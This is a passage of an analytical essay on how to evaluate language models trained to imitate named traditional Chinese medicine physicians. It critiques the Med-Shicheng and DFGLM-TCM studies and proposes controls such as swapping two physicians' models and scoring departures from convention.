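| Herbal omission | No licorice to harmonise the formula | No instruction to boil the aconite first |
| Herbal commission | An unnecessary 15 g of Chinese yam | 30 g of raw *chuanwu* |
| Drug omission | No advice to take naproxen with food | No treatment for severe anaemia caused by heavy periods |
| Drug commission | A few days of paracetamol that she does not need | Naproxen for a patient who takes warfarin |

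Recall measures only omissions, and precision measures only additions. Neither measures how serious an error is or whether instructions are missing. Both kinds of error matter for drugs too. In the MYCIN study's meningitis cases, a score that counted only omissions would have rated the hospital's doctors perfect, even though they prescribed unnecessary drugs. Each extra drug has its own side effects and interactions.

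The Chinese rules on prescription review could serve as a scale of severity, because they tie the pharmacist's response to how serious the problem is. If a prescription is unsuitable, the pharmacist informs the doctor and recommends a change. If the doctor declines, the pharmacist records the case for later review. If the error is serious, the pharmacist must refuse to dispense the medicine and report the matter. Raters could place each of a model's prescriptions, whether for herbs or drugs, in one of three groups: dispense, ask for a change, or refuse.

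A separate count of the prescriptions a pharmacist would refuse shows failures that an average score can hide. Suppose one model writes 100 prescriptions, each with a slight flaw, and raters give them all 4 out of 5. Another model writes 98 perfect prescriptions, which score 5, and two that could kill, which score 1. The second model averages 4.92 and the first 4.00, but a pharmacist would refuse two of the second model's prescriptions and none of the first's.

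Detecting rare errors also requires many cases. If raters found no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 50 prescriptions, the number in the pneumonia review, it could be nearly 6%. A study of that size can show that a model usually prescribes sensibly, but a hospital that writes thousands of prescriptions a week would need a much larger study before relying on the model.

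## Models trained to imitate named physicians

A prescription can be safe and sensible but differ from the one a particular doctor would write, so developers who want to reproduce one doctor's practice have to test separately whether the model matches it. In the late 1970s, before language models, a computer program in China diagnosed and treated liver disease in the manner of the specialist Guan Youbo. Programs of that period, like MYCIN, followed rules that people had written out, so a reader could check which of a doctor's habits they contained. A language model learns from examples, and its developers have to find out after training which habits it has picked up.

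*From Physician Expertise to Clinical Agents* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) describes Med-Shicheng, a project that trained one small model on the work of five eminent TCM physicians: Du Huaitang, Gu Xiaohong, Wang Fengchun, Qin Bowei and Zhao Shaoqin. The project's name comes from the Chinese term for handing knowledge down from master to apprentice. For each patient, the model explains how the illness arose, names the syndrome and treatment principle, prescribes herbs, justifies them, predicts how to change them as symptoms change, and gives advice. It has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, and can run on a consumer graphics card.

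### Five stages of training

The team started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open general-purpose model. Three stages taught it TCM in general, and two more taught it the five physicians.

| Stage | Training material | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Further pretraining | 1.65 million texts from textbooks, ten TCM schools and research papers | General TCM knowledge |
| 2. Fine-tuning | 302,000 examples from patient records, consultations, examinations and reference books | The usual steps from symptoms to prescription |
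| 3. Reinforcement learning | 96,000 high-scoring answers to general cases | More flexible reasoning |
| 4. Fine-tuning on the physicians | About 500,000 examples, including the five physicians' cases | Each physician's ideas and habits |
| 5. Preference training | 381,000 answers labelled desirable or undesirable | A stronger pull towards the physician's own choices |

After the second stage, the model's treatment plans were too rigid. In the third stage, the model wrote ten answers to each question, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored them, and the team kept those scoring above 8.5.

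In the fourth stage, a program searched each physician's books and articles for the three passages closest to each of that physician's cases and added them to the input. Mrs Wu's case might come with a page on which Dr Shen explains why she strengthens the spleen first. The passages probably also help the model tell the five physicians apart, as the author codes did in the study of PET reports. The training material for this stage included general examination questions so that the model would not forget its earlier training.

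In the last stage, the team trained the model on examples of good and bad imitation. The physician's own answer to a case always counted as desirable. A scoring model compared other answers to the same case with the physician's. Those more than 90% similar in meaning counted as desirable, and those less than 60% similar as undesirable. The training method, KTO, makes the trained model more likely to write desirable answers and less likely to write undesirable ones. It needs only one label per answer, whereas Chen and colleagues' safety training needed pairs of answers.

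An overall similarity score can miss a doctor's habits. Suppose an answer for Mrs Wu contains everything in Dr Shen's plan except white atractylodes, which Dr Shen adds for almost everyone. If the answer is long, most of it would still match, so it could easily pass 90% and count as desirable despite lacking the herb that distinguishes her plan. An answer with all her herbs but a different explanation might score lower.

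The last stage used nearly 190 labelled answers for each of the physicians' own 2,022 cases, so models must have written most of the answers. The paper's token totals for the last four stages look wrong, because they imply between eight and 26 tokens per example, while a complete answer is longer than 1,500 tokens.

Luo and colleagues say that one model can learn all five physicians' practices without confusing them. They did not train a separate model for each physician, so we don't know whether mixing the five worsened the model's performance. Lingdan-V2's score improved most when its reference prescriptions came from a single doctor, which suggests that mixing might have done so.

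### Disciples as raters

Wang Fengchun, Qin Bowei and Zhao Shaoqin are dead, Du Huaitang is over 90, and Gu Xiaohong, a corresponding author of the paper, is over 60. The team estimated that scoring every case would take nearly a week of concentrated work, so it asked the physicians' apprentices and students to score them. Gu assessed some randomly chosen answers without knowing which model had written them, but the paper reports no separate result for these assessments.

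The paper reports 18 raters, all with senior titles, but its itemised list has 17: four each for Zhao and Wang, and three each for Qin, Du and Gu. Of those 17, six have full senior titles, six have associate senior titles and five have only intermediate titles.

Each rater read eight models' answers to five cases, without seeing the models' names, and scored the answers from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The team had agreed on the criteria using the Delphi method.

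| Criterion | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the physician | 50% |
| Consistency with TCM theory | 20% |
| Safety | 10% |
| Completeness | 10% |
| Fluency | 10% |

These weights suit a study of imitation, but the total is a poor guide to whether a plan is safe, because one extra point for similarity offsets the loss of five points for safety. Similarity is also a single score for both diagnosis and treatment, so a rater cannot record that a model's diagnosis resembles the physician's but its treatment does not.

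The form gives an estimated time of 60 minutes for all 40 answers, which is 90 seconds to read and score a text of more than 1,500 tokens.

Disciples are still an obvious choice of evaluator because they may know which herb their teacher reached for first, which textbook advice he ignored and how he talked about a stubborn case, including things he never wrote down. An outside expert would have to rely on the same publications as the model. Some disciples' knowledge may be second-hand, though, if they learned a dead physician's methods from his writings and from other students.

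Loyalty could bias the scores mainly if the raters can guess which answer is the imitation. A disciple who wants the teacher's legacy to survive might then score it generously, or harshly if no imitation seems worthy of the teacher. Gu's students had another reason to be generous, since their teacher helped lead the project. Med-Shicheng's answers gave raters some clues, because the model had learned from the physicians' own case records and wrote more briefly than the large general-purpose models. Some raters may also have remembered the cases, and could then have compared an answer with the prescription their teacher actually gave.

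Like Nie and colleagues' pneumonia review, the study has no scores for human answers as a comparison. Raters could have scored the physician's own plan for each case as a ninth, unlabelled answer.

### One point between two models

Med-Shicheng was compared mainly with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all released in 2025. The table shows the average scores disciples gave Med-Shicheng for similarity to each physician, with the spread of their ratings. The last two columns show Med-Shicheng's rank among these five models with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges, calculated from the differences in total score that the paper reports.

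| Physician | Cases | Disciples' similarity score | Place with GPT-5 as judge | Place with DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du Huaitang | 872 | Close to the top | 4th | 5th |
| Gu Xiaohong | 570 | 6.13 ± 1.77 (2nd) | 5th | 5th |
| Wang Fengchun | 140 | 6.90 ± 1.55 (1st) | 5th | 3rd |
| Qin Bowei | 280 | 7.33 ± 0.98 (1st) | 5th | 5th |
| Zhao Shaoqin | 160 | 6.10 ± 1.73 (2nd) | 4th | 2nd |

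DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model, scored highest on Gu's cases, averaging 6.20 ± 1.82 against 6.13 for the model trained on 570 of Gu's cases. Three raters scored five cases each, so each average comes from 15 ratings, and the totals of 93 and 92 differ by one point on one rating. On Zhao's cases, DeepSeek-R1 led by 6.6 to 6.1, a gap that could easily arise by chance with 20 ratings for each model.

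Med-Shicheng's first-place rankings are better evidence of imitation, especially on Qin's cases, where the ratings varied least. The scores do not show that it imitates Qin more closely than Gu, because different people rated the two sets of cases and Qin's disciples may be more generous.

It is also unclear which part of the training helped, because the team did not have raters score the model after each stage. The nearest comparison is with Tianyi, the group's earlier TCM-specialised model, which was trained on the same general texts but had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On Zhao's cases, Tianyi scored 5.05 for similarity, Med-Shicheng 6.10 and GPT-5 4.45. The gain of about one point over Tianyi could come from any of the four later stages, including the two that taught general TCM. Tianyi was also trained on some material from the five physicians, because the general texts included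 their research papers and case studies.

After the scoring, the team briefly interviewed the raters. All of them said models such as DeepSeek and Gemini reasoned rigorously but wrote too much and differed markedly from the raters' own teachers in diagnostic thinking and choice of medicines. They found Med-Shicheng more comfortable to read and closer to their teachers in style, length, reasoning and prescribing habits.

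These opinions are hard to reconcile with the scores, since DeepSeek-R1 received the highest similarity score for two of the five physicians. The raters may have learned the models' names before the interview, which would have made it easier to express a preference for the home-grown model. They also praised Med-Shicheng for following the conventions of TCM case records, but any model trained on enough records could learn these conventions, regardless of who wrote the records.

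### Why the model judges disagreed

Both model judges scored DeepSeek-R1 higher than Med-Shicheng on every physician's cases, by 0.4 to 6.8 points out of 55. On Qin's cases, the disciples gave Med-Shicheng the highest similarity score, but both model judges scored all four large models higher. The paper says the judges ranked Med-Shicheng fourth on these cases, but the score differences it reports put Med-Shicheng fifth.

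Luo and colleagues conclude that the judges have a general knowledge of TCM but miss what is distinctive about a particular master. That may be true, but the judges and the disciples also used different scoring forms. The judges' form awarded five points for completeness and ten each for the explanation of the illness, the syndrome, the treatment principle, the prescription and the use of the physician's special theories. Only 12 of the 55 points explicitly concerned the physician's characteristic ideas, although most of the others depended on agreement with the reference answer from the physician's case. The instructions also contained no sample of the physician's other work, so a judge had to recognise the physician's habits from one reference answer. The team could have tested whether the judges or the forms caused the disagreement by giving the judges the disciples' form.

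GPT-5 also seems to have favoured its own answers. On four of the five physicians' cases, its lead over Med-Shicheng was 3.1 to 4.5 points larger when GPT-5 was the judge than when DeepSeek-V3.2 was. DeepSeek-R1's lead over Med-Shicheng showed no such pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 placed Med-Shicheng last on three physicians' cases, even though it had selected answers used in Med-Shicheng's third stage of training, which might have biased it towards Med-Shicheng.

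The prescription score is the most informative part of the judges' form because nine of its ten points came from the share of the physician's herbs that the model included. On this score, Med-Shicheng stayed within 1.4 points of all four large models. A model trained on a physician's cases thus recovered about as many of that physician's herbs as models hundreds of times larger without such training. This is impressive for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it is not clear evidence that the model learned expert-specific practice. Med-Shicheng fell behind mostly on other scores. On Gu's cases, DeepSeek-R1 led by about three points out of ten on the treatment principle but scored almost the same on the prescription.

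The disciples must have been responding partly to something other than the herbs, such as the reasoning or the writing. Med-Shicheng's prescriptions did best against DeepSeek-R1's on Zhao's cases, where both judges scored them higher, but Zhao's disciples thought DeepSeek-R1 was more similar to him. On Qin's cases, DeepSeek-R1's prescriptions scored slightly higher, but the disciples preferred Med-Shicheng.

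The disciples' ratings also undermine the paper's explanation of how much material the model needs from a physician. Luo and colleagues attribute the model's weak results on Qin's cases to a shortage of both cases (280) and text from books and articles (about 60,000 tokens). Wang and Zhao left fewer cases but more than 180,000 tokens each, while Du and Gu left little text but over 500 cases each. This explanation fits the judges' scores but not the disciples', in which Qin was one of the two physicians the model imitated best. Five physicians are too few to confirm or rule out the explanation, but the team could test it directly by training on part of Du's 872 cases and then on all of them.

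### A model that had probably seen the answers

HuatuoGPT2-7B, an older TCM-specialised model, did badly on most of the physicians' cases. On Du's cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave it the highest scores of all for prescriptions and treatment principles, but very low scores for everything else. The team read the model's answers and found that the prescriptions and treatment principles were identical to Du's in about half the cases, while the rest of the answer was rarely right.

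HuatuoGPT2 had probably seen these cases in training. Du's books and case records are widely available, and a doctor who understood a patient well enough to write exactly Du's prescription would normally get the syndrome right too. An identical prescription with the wrong syndrome therefore suggests memorization rather than clinical skill.

Du's disciples gave HuatuoGPT2 the same average similarity score as DeepSeek-R1. The score was reasonable, since the prescriptions were like Du's. But a high similarity score cannot show whether a model could treat a new patient as Du would. If Mrs Wu's case were in a textbook, a model could reproduce Dr Shen's prescription for her perfectly and still be unable to predict what Dr Shen would give the next patient.

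The same doubt applies to the other models, whose training data are mostly secret, and to Med-Shicheng. Med-Shicheng's general texts and its collection of physicians' writings both contain published work by the five physicians, and such work often includes cases. The team says that it collected the test data independently but does not describe searching those texts for the test cases. Unpublished cases would be a safer test, as would patients whom a still-practising physician saw after the training ended.

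### An influenza trial with one formula

The team also tested the model on patients from a registered clinical trial of Gu's treatment for influenza in children. Each model received a child's history, symptoms and signs and wrote a prescription, without any examples to follow. Its score was the average overlap between the herbs it prescribed and those in the prescription used in the trial.

| Model | Herb overlap (%) | Reported spread |
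|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.3 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 38.4 | 9.7 |
| Med-Shicheng | 37.0 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 21.6 | 19.3 |
| Tianyi | 17.2 | 10.1 |

HuatuoGPT2 is missing because it produced only meaningless descriptions of the symptoms.

The target was almost certainly one fixed formula. The publication that the team cites for the trial evaluates the Qingxuan Daozhi formula in children with influenza and a single syndrome, accumulated heat in the lungs and stomach. MedPath's *A multicenter randomized controlled clinical study of Yinlai Decoction* describes a very similar trial by the same university, in children up to age 12 with the same illness and syndrome. Gu also worked on an animal study of Yinlai Decoction, *Influence of Yinlai decoction on mucosal immunity of mice* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The formula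 name and registration number in the MedPath record differ from those in the Med-Shicheng paper, so these may be two separate trials, but each tests one named formula.

Because the target is fixed, a model that ignored the patient and wrote out the formula every time would score 100%. The test therefore cannot measure whether a model adapts treatment to the individual as Gu does, which is a large part of what the team set out to reproduce. In her clinic, Gu might leave out a herb for a child with diarrhoea or add one for a bad cough. A model that made the same sensible changes would lose points, because a trial needs a standard treatment.

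Because the right answer never changed, a model's scores could vary only if its prescriptions did. Luo and colleagues attribute the wide spread in Med-Shicheng's scores to the small model forgetting some of what it had learned. The spread could also mean that the model responded more to differences between the children. Reading the prescriptions would show which explanation is right.

The test can still measure whether a model has learned the herbs that Gu favours for this illness. Med-Shicheng was trained on 570 of her cases and on her writings, which should have given it a clear advantage, but three general-purpose models scored higher. Many of the matching herbs may be standard for influenza with heat, so a model could prescribe them without having learned anything about Gu. Med-Shicheng scored 15 points higher than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, so its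 training clearly taught it something about TCM prescribing, though not necessarily about Gu's own prescribing.

The paper also does not specify how the team calculated overlap. If the overlap score measured recall, as the judges' form did, longer prescriptions had an advantage.

### Other systems built from physicians' records

A developer can make a physician's experience available without training a model to imitate the physician. In *Research on a traditional Chinese medicine case-based question-answering system*, Duan, Zhou and Li used a language model to extract symptoms, causes, treatment principles and prescriptions from 679 case records by Wang Zhongqi, a renowned physician of the Xin'an school. They linked these in a network covering 41 diseases, and the system answers users' questions by retrieving information from it.

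In an automatic evaluation published in January 2025, the system scored 0.94 out of 1 for faithfulness, meaning its answers kept closely to the records it had found. Faithfulness is easier to check than likeness to a physician, because a reader can compare the answers with the records. It is also a more modest achievement, because a system built on Dr Shen's files could show a student what she gave her last ten patients with cold pain, but not what she would prescribe for a patient unlike any of them.

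Other projects pool several doctors' records. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Lung Cancer Traditional Chinese Medicine Prescription Recommendation*, trained the general-purpose model ChatGLM3 on TCM experts' records of lung cancer patients. The model's accuracy was 67.8% for the top five recommendations and fell to 51.9% for the top 20. It was best at producing the core medicines the experts commonly used. These are the easiest part of a prescription to predict and the least useful for identifying who wrote it. A doctor's personal additions are more likely to come further down the list.

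The system that draws on the most named physicians is for Alzheimer's disease. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary study on construction methods of intelligent agent*, collected published cases and writings by 16 physicians and condensed them into 70 rules that link a syndrome to a treatment. They gave the rules to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a general-purpose model, through its instructions and a searchable library, without training it further.

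The system first checks that the patient's symptoms suggest Alzheimer's disease, then breaks the syndrome into elements such as "kidney qi deficiency", which gives the 16 physicians a common vocabulary. It then produces two plans. For the individual plan, it finds the three physicians whose treatments best fit the patient and chooses one of those treatments. For the group plan, it combines the physicians' experience into one treatment with no physician's name attached.

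In early tests on 49 published cases, the team scored the system's syndromes against the original ones, out of 147 points. Giving each physician a separate step and then choosing among their answers scored 60. Putting all the rules into one set of instructions scored 75, and adding syndromes missing from the rules raised this to 122. Good data evidently mattered more than the arrangement of the steps. But the 49 cases appear to come from the collection that supplied the rules, so the team may have added some of the test answers to the rules.

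For the main evaluation, ten clinicians who treat brain disorders with TCM assessed 30 randomly chosen hospital cases. They scored the group plan, the individual plan and the treatment in the patient's record from 1 to 5 on how reasonable the syndrome and the prescription were, without knowing which was which. The group plan averaged 3.93, the individual plan 3.47 and the original record 3.16. The raters agreed only moderately about which cases each source had handled better, and they agreed least about the individual plans.

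The hospital doctors were at a disadvantage because they had treated patients in the emergency department or on a ward, while raters saw only each patient's age, sex, symptoms, tongue and pulse. A herb prescribed for a problem outside that summary would look like a mistake. The clinicians also did not score Qwen3-Max-Thinking without the library, so how much the 16 physicians contributed to the higher scores is unknown.

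Zhang and colleagues did not ask the ten raters whether each plan resembled the work of the physician it came from. They wanted to support clinical decisions, and reasonableness is the more useful score for that purpose. A developer who wants to preserve one doctor's practice should be wary of this score, because the highest-scoring plan did not represent any particular physician. If a system blended Dr Shen's treatment of Mrs Wu with 15 colleagues' treatments, the doubled poria and the pairing of licorice with *hai zao* would probably disappear. Most raters might consider the blended prescription an improvement, even though it would no longer be Dr Shen's.

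## Telling one physician's practice from general medical knowledge

Suppose a model's plan for Mrs Wu scores 7 out of 10 for similarity to Dr Shen's. The model may have learned expert-specific practice, meaning things Dr Shen does that general medical knowledge would not predict. But Dr Shen shares most of her knowledge with other TCM doctors, so a model that has learned the textbook material will often produce similar plans. A model trained on her notes may score well because it imitates her writing style. The model may also have reproduced Dr Shen's plan from training data that included Mrs Wu's case.

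These explanations lead to different predictions, especially if a second doctor, Dr Lin, treats the same kind of patient.

| Source of the high score | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | The model matches Dr Lin about as well as Dr Shen, and fails where Dr Shen departs from the textbooks |
| Copied phrasing | The score drops when someone rewrites both plans in a neutral style |
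| Memorised cases | The model does much better on cases it could have seen than on new ones |
| Expert-specific practice | The model matches Dr Shen better than Dr Lin, on new cases and in neutral wording |

Several of these can contribute to the same score. Luo and colleagues could not separate them for Med-Shicheng. Its similarity scores were close to those of DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training in any of the five physicians' work.

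Researchers who use language models to predict how a particular person will answer a survey have the same problem, and they have measured it more carefully. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed four sets of such predictions. In one, GPT-4.1 received a detailed profile of each of 1,728 people and predicted their answers to 133 questions with an accuracy of 75.8 out of 100. Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone, without using the profiles, would have scored 76.9. This method also scored higher than the language model's predictions in the other three datasets.

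GPT-4.1's predictions explained 4.4% of the variation in how far each person's answers departed from the average. Reassigning each person's predictions to someone else reduced this to at most 0.04%. The predictions therefore contained some real information about individuals, but most of the model's apparent accuracy came from predicting how people answer in general.

### A model of Professor Hu's prescriptions

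Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DFGLM-TCM*, tried to keep general and personal knowledge apart by giving each its own model. They modelled the practice of Kaiwen Hu of Dongfang Hospital in Beijing, a co-author who has used herbal medicine to prevent and treat tumours for over thirty years. A knowledge module answers general questions about TCM using textbooks, guidelines and research papers, and an experience module suggests what Hu would prescribe. The team trained the two separately, but users reach both through one system.

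Three physicians scored answers to 100 questions from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The knowledge module averaged 4.48, compared with 4.41 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4.36 for GPT-4o, all tested in January 2026. The lead is small given that the questions came from textbooks the module could search, while the other models had no reference material. General-purpose models can evidently reproduce much of the knowledge Hu shares with his profession without seeing any of his cases.

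To build the experience module, the team trained GLM4-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 of Hu's outpatient records from the previous three years and about 2,000 invented cases. For the invented cases, the team extracted chains from the records, each linking symptoms to a syndrome, a prescription and its herbs. Experts reviewed the chains, and the team recombined parts of them into new patients. The chains are reconstructions, so the model may have learned to write tidier reasoning than Hu's own.

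For the test, the team recruited 454 people with lung nodules, small spots that show up on a CT scan. Hu and the model received the same information about each person, including a questionnaire, photographs of the tongue and face, and the scan. Neither had access to the other's prescription. The team had not used any of these cases to train the model or to choose between versions of it, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. It is unclear, though, whether any of the 454 people had been Hu's patients before. If so, the training records could include their earlier prescriptions.

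The module scored 8.95, apparently out of 10. The team then trained it further on general TCM knowledge, and its score on the same patients fell to 7.52.

| Part of the score | Trained on Hu's cases | After further training on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of herbs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Herbs suited to the disease | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| How the herbs are combined | 3.17 | 1.75 |
| Herbs that Hu often uses | 1.50 | 0.98 |
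| Safety | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Total | 8.95 | 7.52 |

Five senior clinicians wrote the rubric. Fixed rules determined every part of the score except the combination of herbs, which two associate chief physicians scored without knowing which prescription was Hu's. Their scores agreed closely (ICC = 0.968), and a chief physician settled the few disagreements. TCM doctors seldom agree so closely about prescriptions, so the rubric probably left the two scorers little to interpret.

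### What 8.95 points measure

Safety and speed contribute 2.33 points, and neither measures resemblance to Hu. The safety score covers only forbidden pairs and toxic herbs, so it could not detect an unsuitable dose or a herb that interacts with the patient's other medicines.

The score for Hu's usual herbs reflects his practice but doesn't depend on the patient. The first version of the model earned the full 1.50 points every time because each prescription covered more than 90% of a fixed list of herbs that Hu often uses. If coverage means the share of the list included in a prescription, the list has at most 22 herbs, because the shortest prescriptions had only 20. The model then prescribed nearly the whole list to all 454 people. If coverage instead means the share of prescribed herbs that came from the list, the list could be longer. Either way, a model could get full marks by copying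 herbs from the list without using any information about the patient.

That leaves the score for herb combinations as the main evidence that the model followed Hu's decisions for particular patients, but this score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The team did not score the original GLM4-32B, any leading general-purpose model or any of Hu's colleagues on the same cases. The patients were also similar, since they all had lung nodules and the team excluded anyone with another illness that would affect the prescription. If Hu's department has a standard approach to nodules, a colleague who followed it might score nearly as well as the model.

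### Why did general knowledge lower the score?

Similarity fell more than the totals did. Without safety and speed, it fell from 6.62 to 4.65, while faster answers added half a point to the total. If the first model had matched Hu only because it knew TCM well, extra TCM knowledge should not have lowered its similarity so much, so some of the match must have come from Hu's records.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that developers should keep general knowledge and one expert's experience separate. Textbook advice may have displaced some of Hu's habits, but the order of training could also explain the fall. The model was trained first on Hu's 7,000 cases and then on 16,021 general examples. In any subject, models tend to forget part of what they have learned when they are later trained on something else. Training on general TCM first and Hu's cases last, the order used for Med-Shicheng, might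 have avoided the problem.

The further training also cut the model's average time per prescription from 23.5 to 9.7 seconds. A model of the same size on the same equipment usually answers faster because it writes less. The prescriptions still had the expected number of herbs, so the model may have stopped writing out the steps from symptoms to herbs, which could have affected its choice of herbs.

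Another possible explanation is that the second model adapted its prescriptions more to each patient and so used fewer of Hu's favourite herbs, in which case its lower score would not mean worse prescriptions. The team could test these explanations by reversing the order of training, replacing the general TCM examples with the same amount of unrelated text, and checking how much each model's prescriptions vary between patients.

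The survey research is another reason not to blame the content of the extra training too quickly. Ahn and colleagues tested two models before and after training them on people's own survey answers. After training, both were worse at predicting how a person's answers to particular questions would differ from the average. In one case, the share of this variation they explained fell from 5.7% to 0.5%. If training on the right people's answers can make predictions worse, then worse predictions after training on textbooks do not prove that textbook knowledge conflicts with Hu's experience.

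### A month in primary care

Zhong's team also made the system available at three primary-care hospitals for a month and surveyed 35 physicians. Twenty-five agreed that the prescriptions modelled on Hu's were suitable as a reference, and 29 were willing to keep using the system, but 31 thought it needed more work before routine use. Fifteen did not agree that their workload had stayed about the same.

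The team used no control group and did not measure whether the physicians prescribed differently. It also did not ask in the survey whether the suggestions resembled Hu's practice, which physicians who had never worked with him could hardly have judged. A model that gave sensible general advice might have received the same answers.

### Training a comparison model

To find out how much a model has learned from Dr Shen in particular, a team needs to compare it with a second model trained on records from a mixture of other doctors. Both should start from the same general-purpose model and train for equally long on the same number of records, in the same format and about the same diseases. If both score 7 against Dr Shen's prescriptions, training on her cases rather than other doctors' made no difference to the score. Comparing her model with the original general-purpose model would be less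 informative, because any set of TCM records might teach a model to write better prescriptions.

Comparing the model with a simple baseline also helps. For a lung-nodule study, the baseline could be the 20 herbs that doctors most often prescribe for the condition, which is equivalent to the average answer in a survey. A model that cannot beat this baseline has probably learned little about the physician or the patient.

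### Swapping two physicians

A swap goes further by comparing each of two physicians' models with both physicians. Suppose one model learns from Dr Shen and the other from Dr Lin. Both doctors and both models then prescribe for the same new patients, and raters score each model's prescriptions from 1 to 10 for similarity to each doctor's.

| | Compared with Dr Shen | Compared with Dr Lin |
|---|---|---|
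| Dr Shen's model | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Dr Lin's model | 6.6 | 6.9 |

The matched scores, 7.0 and 6.9, average 6.95, and the mismatched scores average 6.55, so only 0.4 points are specific to the physician, which the matched scores alone would not show. The other 6.55 points come from whatever the two doctors and their models have in common, such as TCM training, the patients' disease, the format of the records and the raters' generosity.

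Both models need to be tested against both doctors because one model may be better overall and one doctor may be easier to match. Dr Shen's model does 0.5 points better with Dr Shen than with Dr Lin, and Dr Lin's model does 0.3 points better with Dr Lin than with Dr Shen. Averaging these two gains gives 0.4 points and cancels the effects of a better model or an easier doctor.

A gap of 0.4 points is easy to miss in a small study. Suppose the difference between the two models' scores on a single case has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 15 cases, the average difference would have a margin of error of nearly 0.8 points. The team would need about 110 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

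The choice of the second doctor affects what the gap means. If Dr Lin follows Liu Wansu's cooling tradition and Dr Shen follows Li Dongyuan's warming one, a model could tell them apart by learning the two schools, without learning anything specific to either doctor. If the two doctors studied under the same teacher and work in the same clinic, a gap is better evidence of individual practice, but it will probably be smaller. A team with enough money could make both comparisons.

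A swap should be feasible for Hu's model, because other specialists also have large collections of lung-nodule cases. Ye, Gao and colleagues built a database of the nodule patients who visited Gao Xue's clinic in Shenzhen between September 2021 and December 2022, and used it in *基于数据挖掘分析治疗肺结节用药规律* to find the herbs and combinations she preferred. A model trained on her cases could prescribe for Hu's 454 patients. Even without a second model, Zhong's team could compare each prescription from Hu's model with one that Hu wrote for a different patient. If the score barely changed, the model would mostly be reproducing Hu's standard prescription.

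### Cases where the physician departs from convention

Any competent doctor would make most of the decisions Dr Shen makes, so a model's overall score can hide whether it has learned the few that are particular to her. Suppose she doubles the usual dose of poria for 20 of 100 patients. A model that never doubles it is right 80% of the time. Another model doubles it for 30 patients, including 15 of Dr Shen's 20. It is right for those 15 and for 65 of the other 80, so it also scores 80%, even though only this model has learned something about when she doubles the dose.

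Evaluators should score departures from common practice separately, counting both those of Dr Shen's that the model predicts and those it wrongly adds. They need to identify Dr Shen's departures before seeing the model's answers, perhaps by asking several other doctors to prescribe for the same patients and noting where Dr Shen differs from all of them.

Some departures are the same for almost every patient, such as Dr Shen's use of white atractylodes, while others depend on the case. Ahn and colleagues made a similar distinction between a person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers and their reactions to particular questions. In the dataset where they could measure both, the reactions to particular questions accounted for about 8.5 times as much of the variation, but the language model captured only about a tenth of them. The proportions may be quite different for prescriptions,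 but a test that rewards a model for prescribing Dr Shen's favourite herbs without checking which patients receive them could miss most of what makes her practice individual.

### Neutral wording and repeated cases

To rule out copied phrasing, the team can put both prescriptions into the same plain format before anyone rates them. Some radiology systems similarly decide on the findings before choosing the words. If Dr Shen's model beats the comparison model only in the original wording, it has learned her phrasing rather than how she prescribes.

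The last control measures how consistent Dr Shen is. Several weeks after the first test, she prescribes again for some of the same written cases, which have minor details changed and are mixed with new ones so that she is less likely to recognise them. If her two prescriptions for Mrs Wu have an overlap of 0.6, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to reach 0.9.

Such repeats also show how much a model could learn about a person. When people in one of Ahn's datasets answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation in their departures from the average was stable. The language model accounted for about 5% of the variation, so most of what it missed was predictable in principle. Zhong's team did not report a similar test of Hu, so we cannot tell whether the remaining differences between him and their model come from the model's errors or from normal variation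 in his prescribing.

### Formulas that outdid their psychologists

Psychologists were modelling individual clinicians decades before language models existed. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced the ratings:

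predicted rating = constant + weight 1 × score 1 + … + weight 11 × score 11

On average, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the psychologist's own ratings. The psychologists were probably not multiplying 11 numbers in their heads, though. Researchers call such models "paramorphic", meaning that they imitate the results of someone's thinking but don't necessarily describe the process. According to Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), hundreds of studies have found these models useful even when they do not match how people think. A language model can learn more complicated patterns than a weighted sum, but prescribing the same herbs as Dr Shen still does not show that it reasons as she does, even if it writes a plausible explanation.

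The formulas also predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than 25 of the 29 psychologists Goldberg had derived them from. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Goldberg attributed the difference to people applying their own rules inconsistently because they get tired, bored and distracted, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores.

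In his figures, the best possible formula of this kind had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses, and the psychologists' formulas had an average correlation of 0.68 with the best one. Multiplying the two gives the formulas' accuracy, 0.31. The psychologists' judgements had a correlation of only 0.77 with their own formulas, which reduces 0.31 to 0.24. They regained about 0.05, less than they lost through this inconsistency, by making sound judgements that the formulas did not capture. The resulting 0.29 differs from the reported 0.28 because of averaging and rounding.

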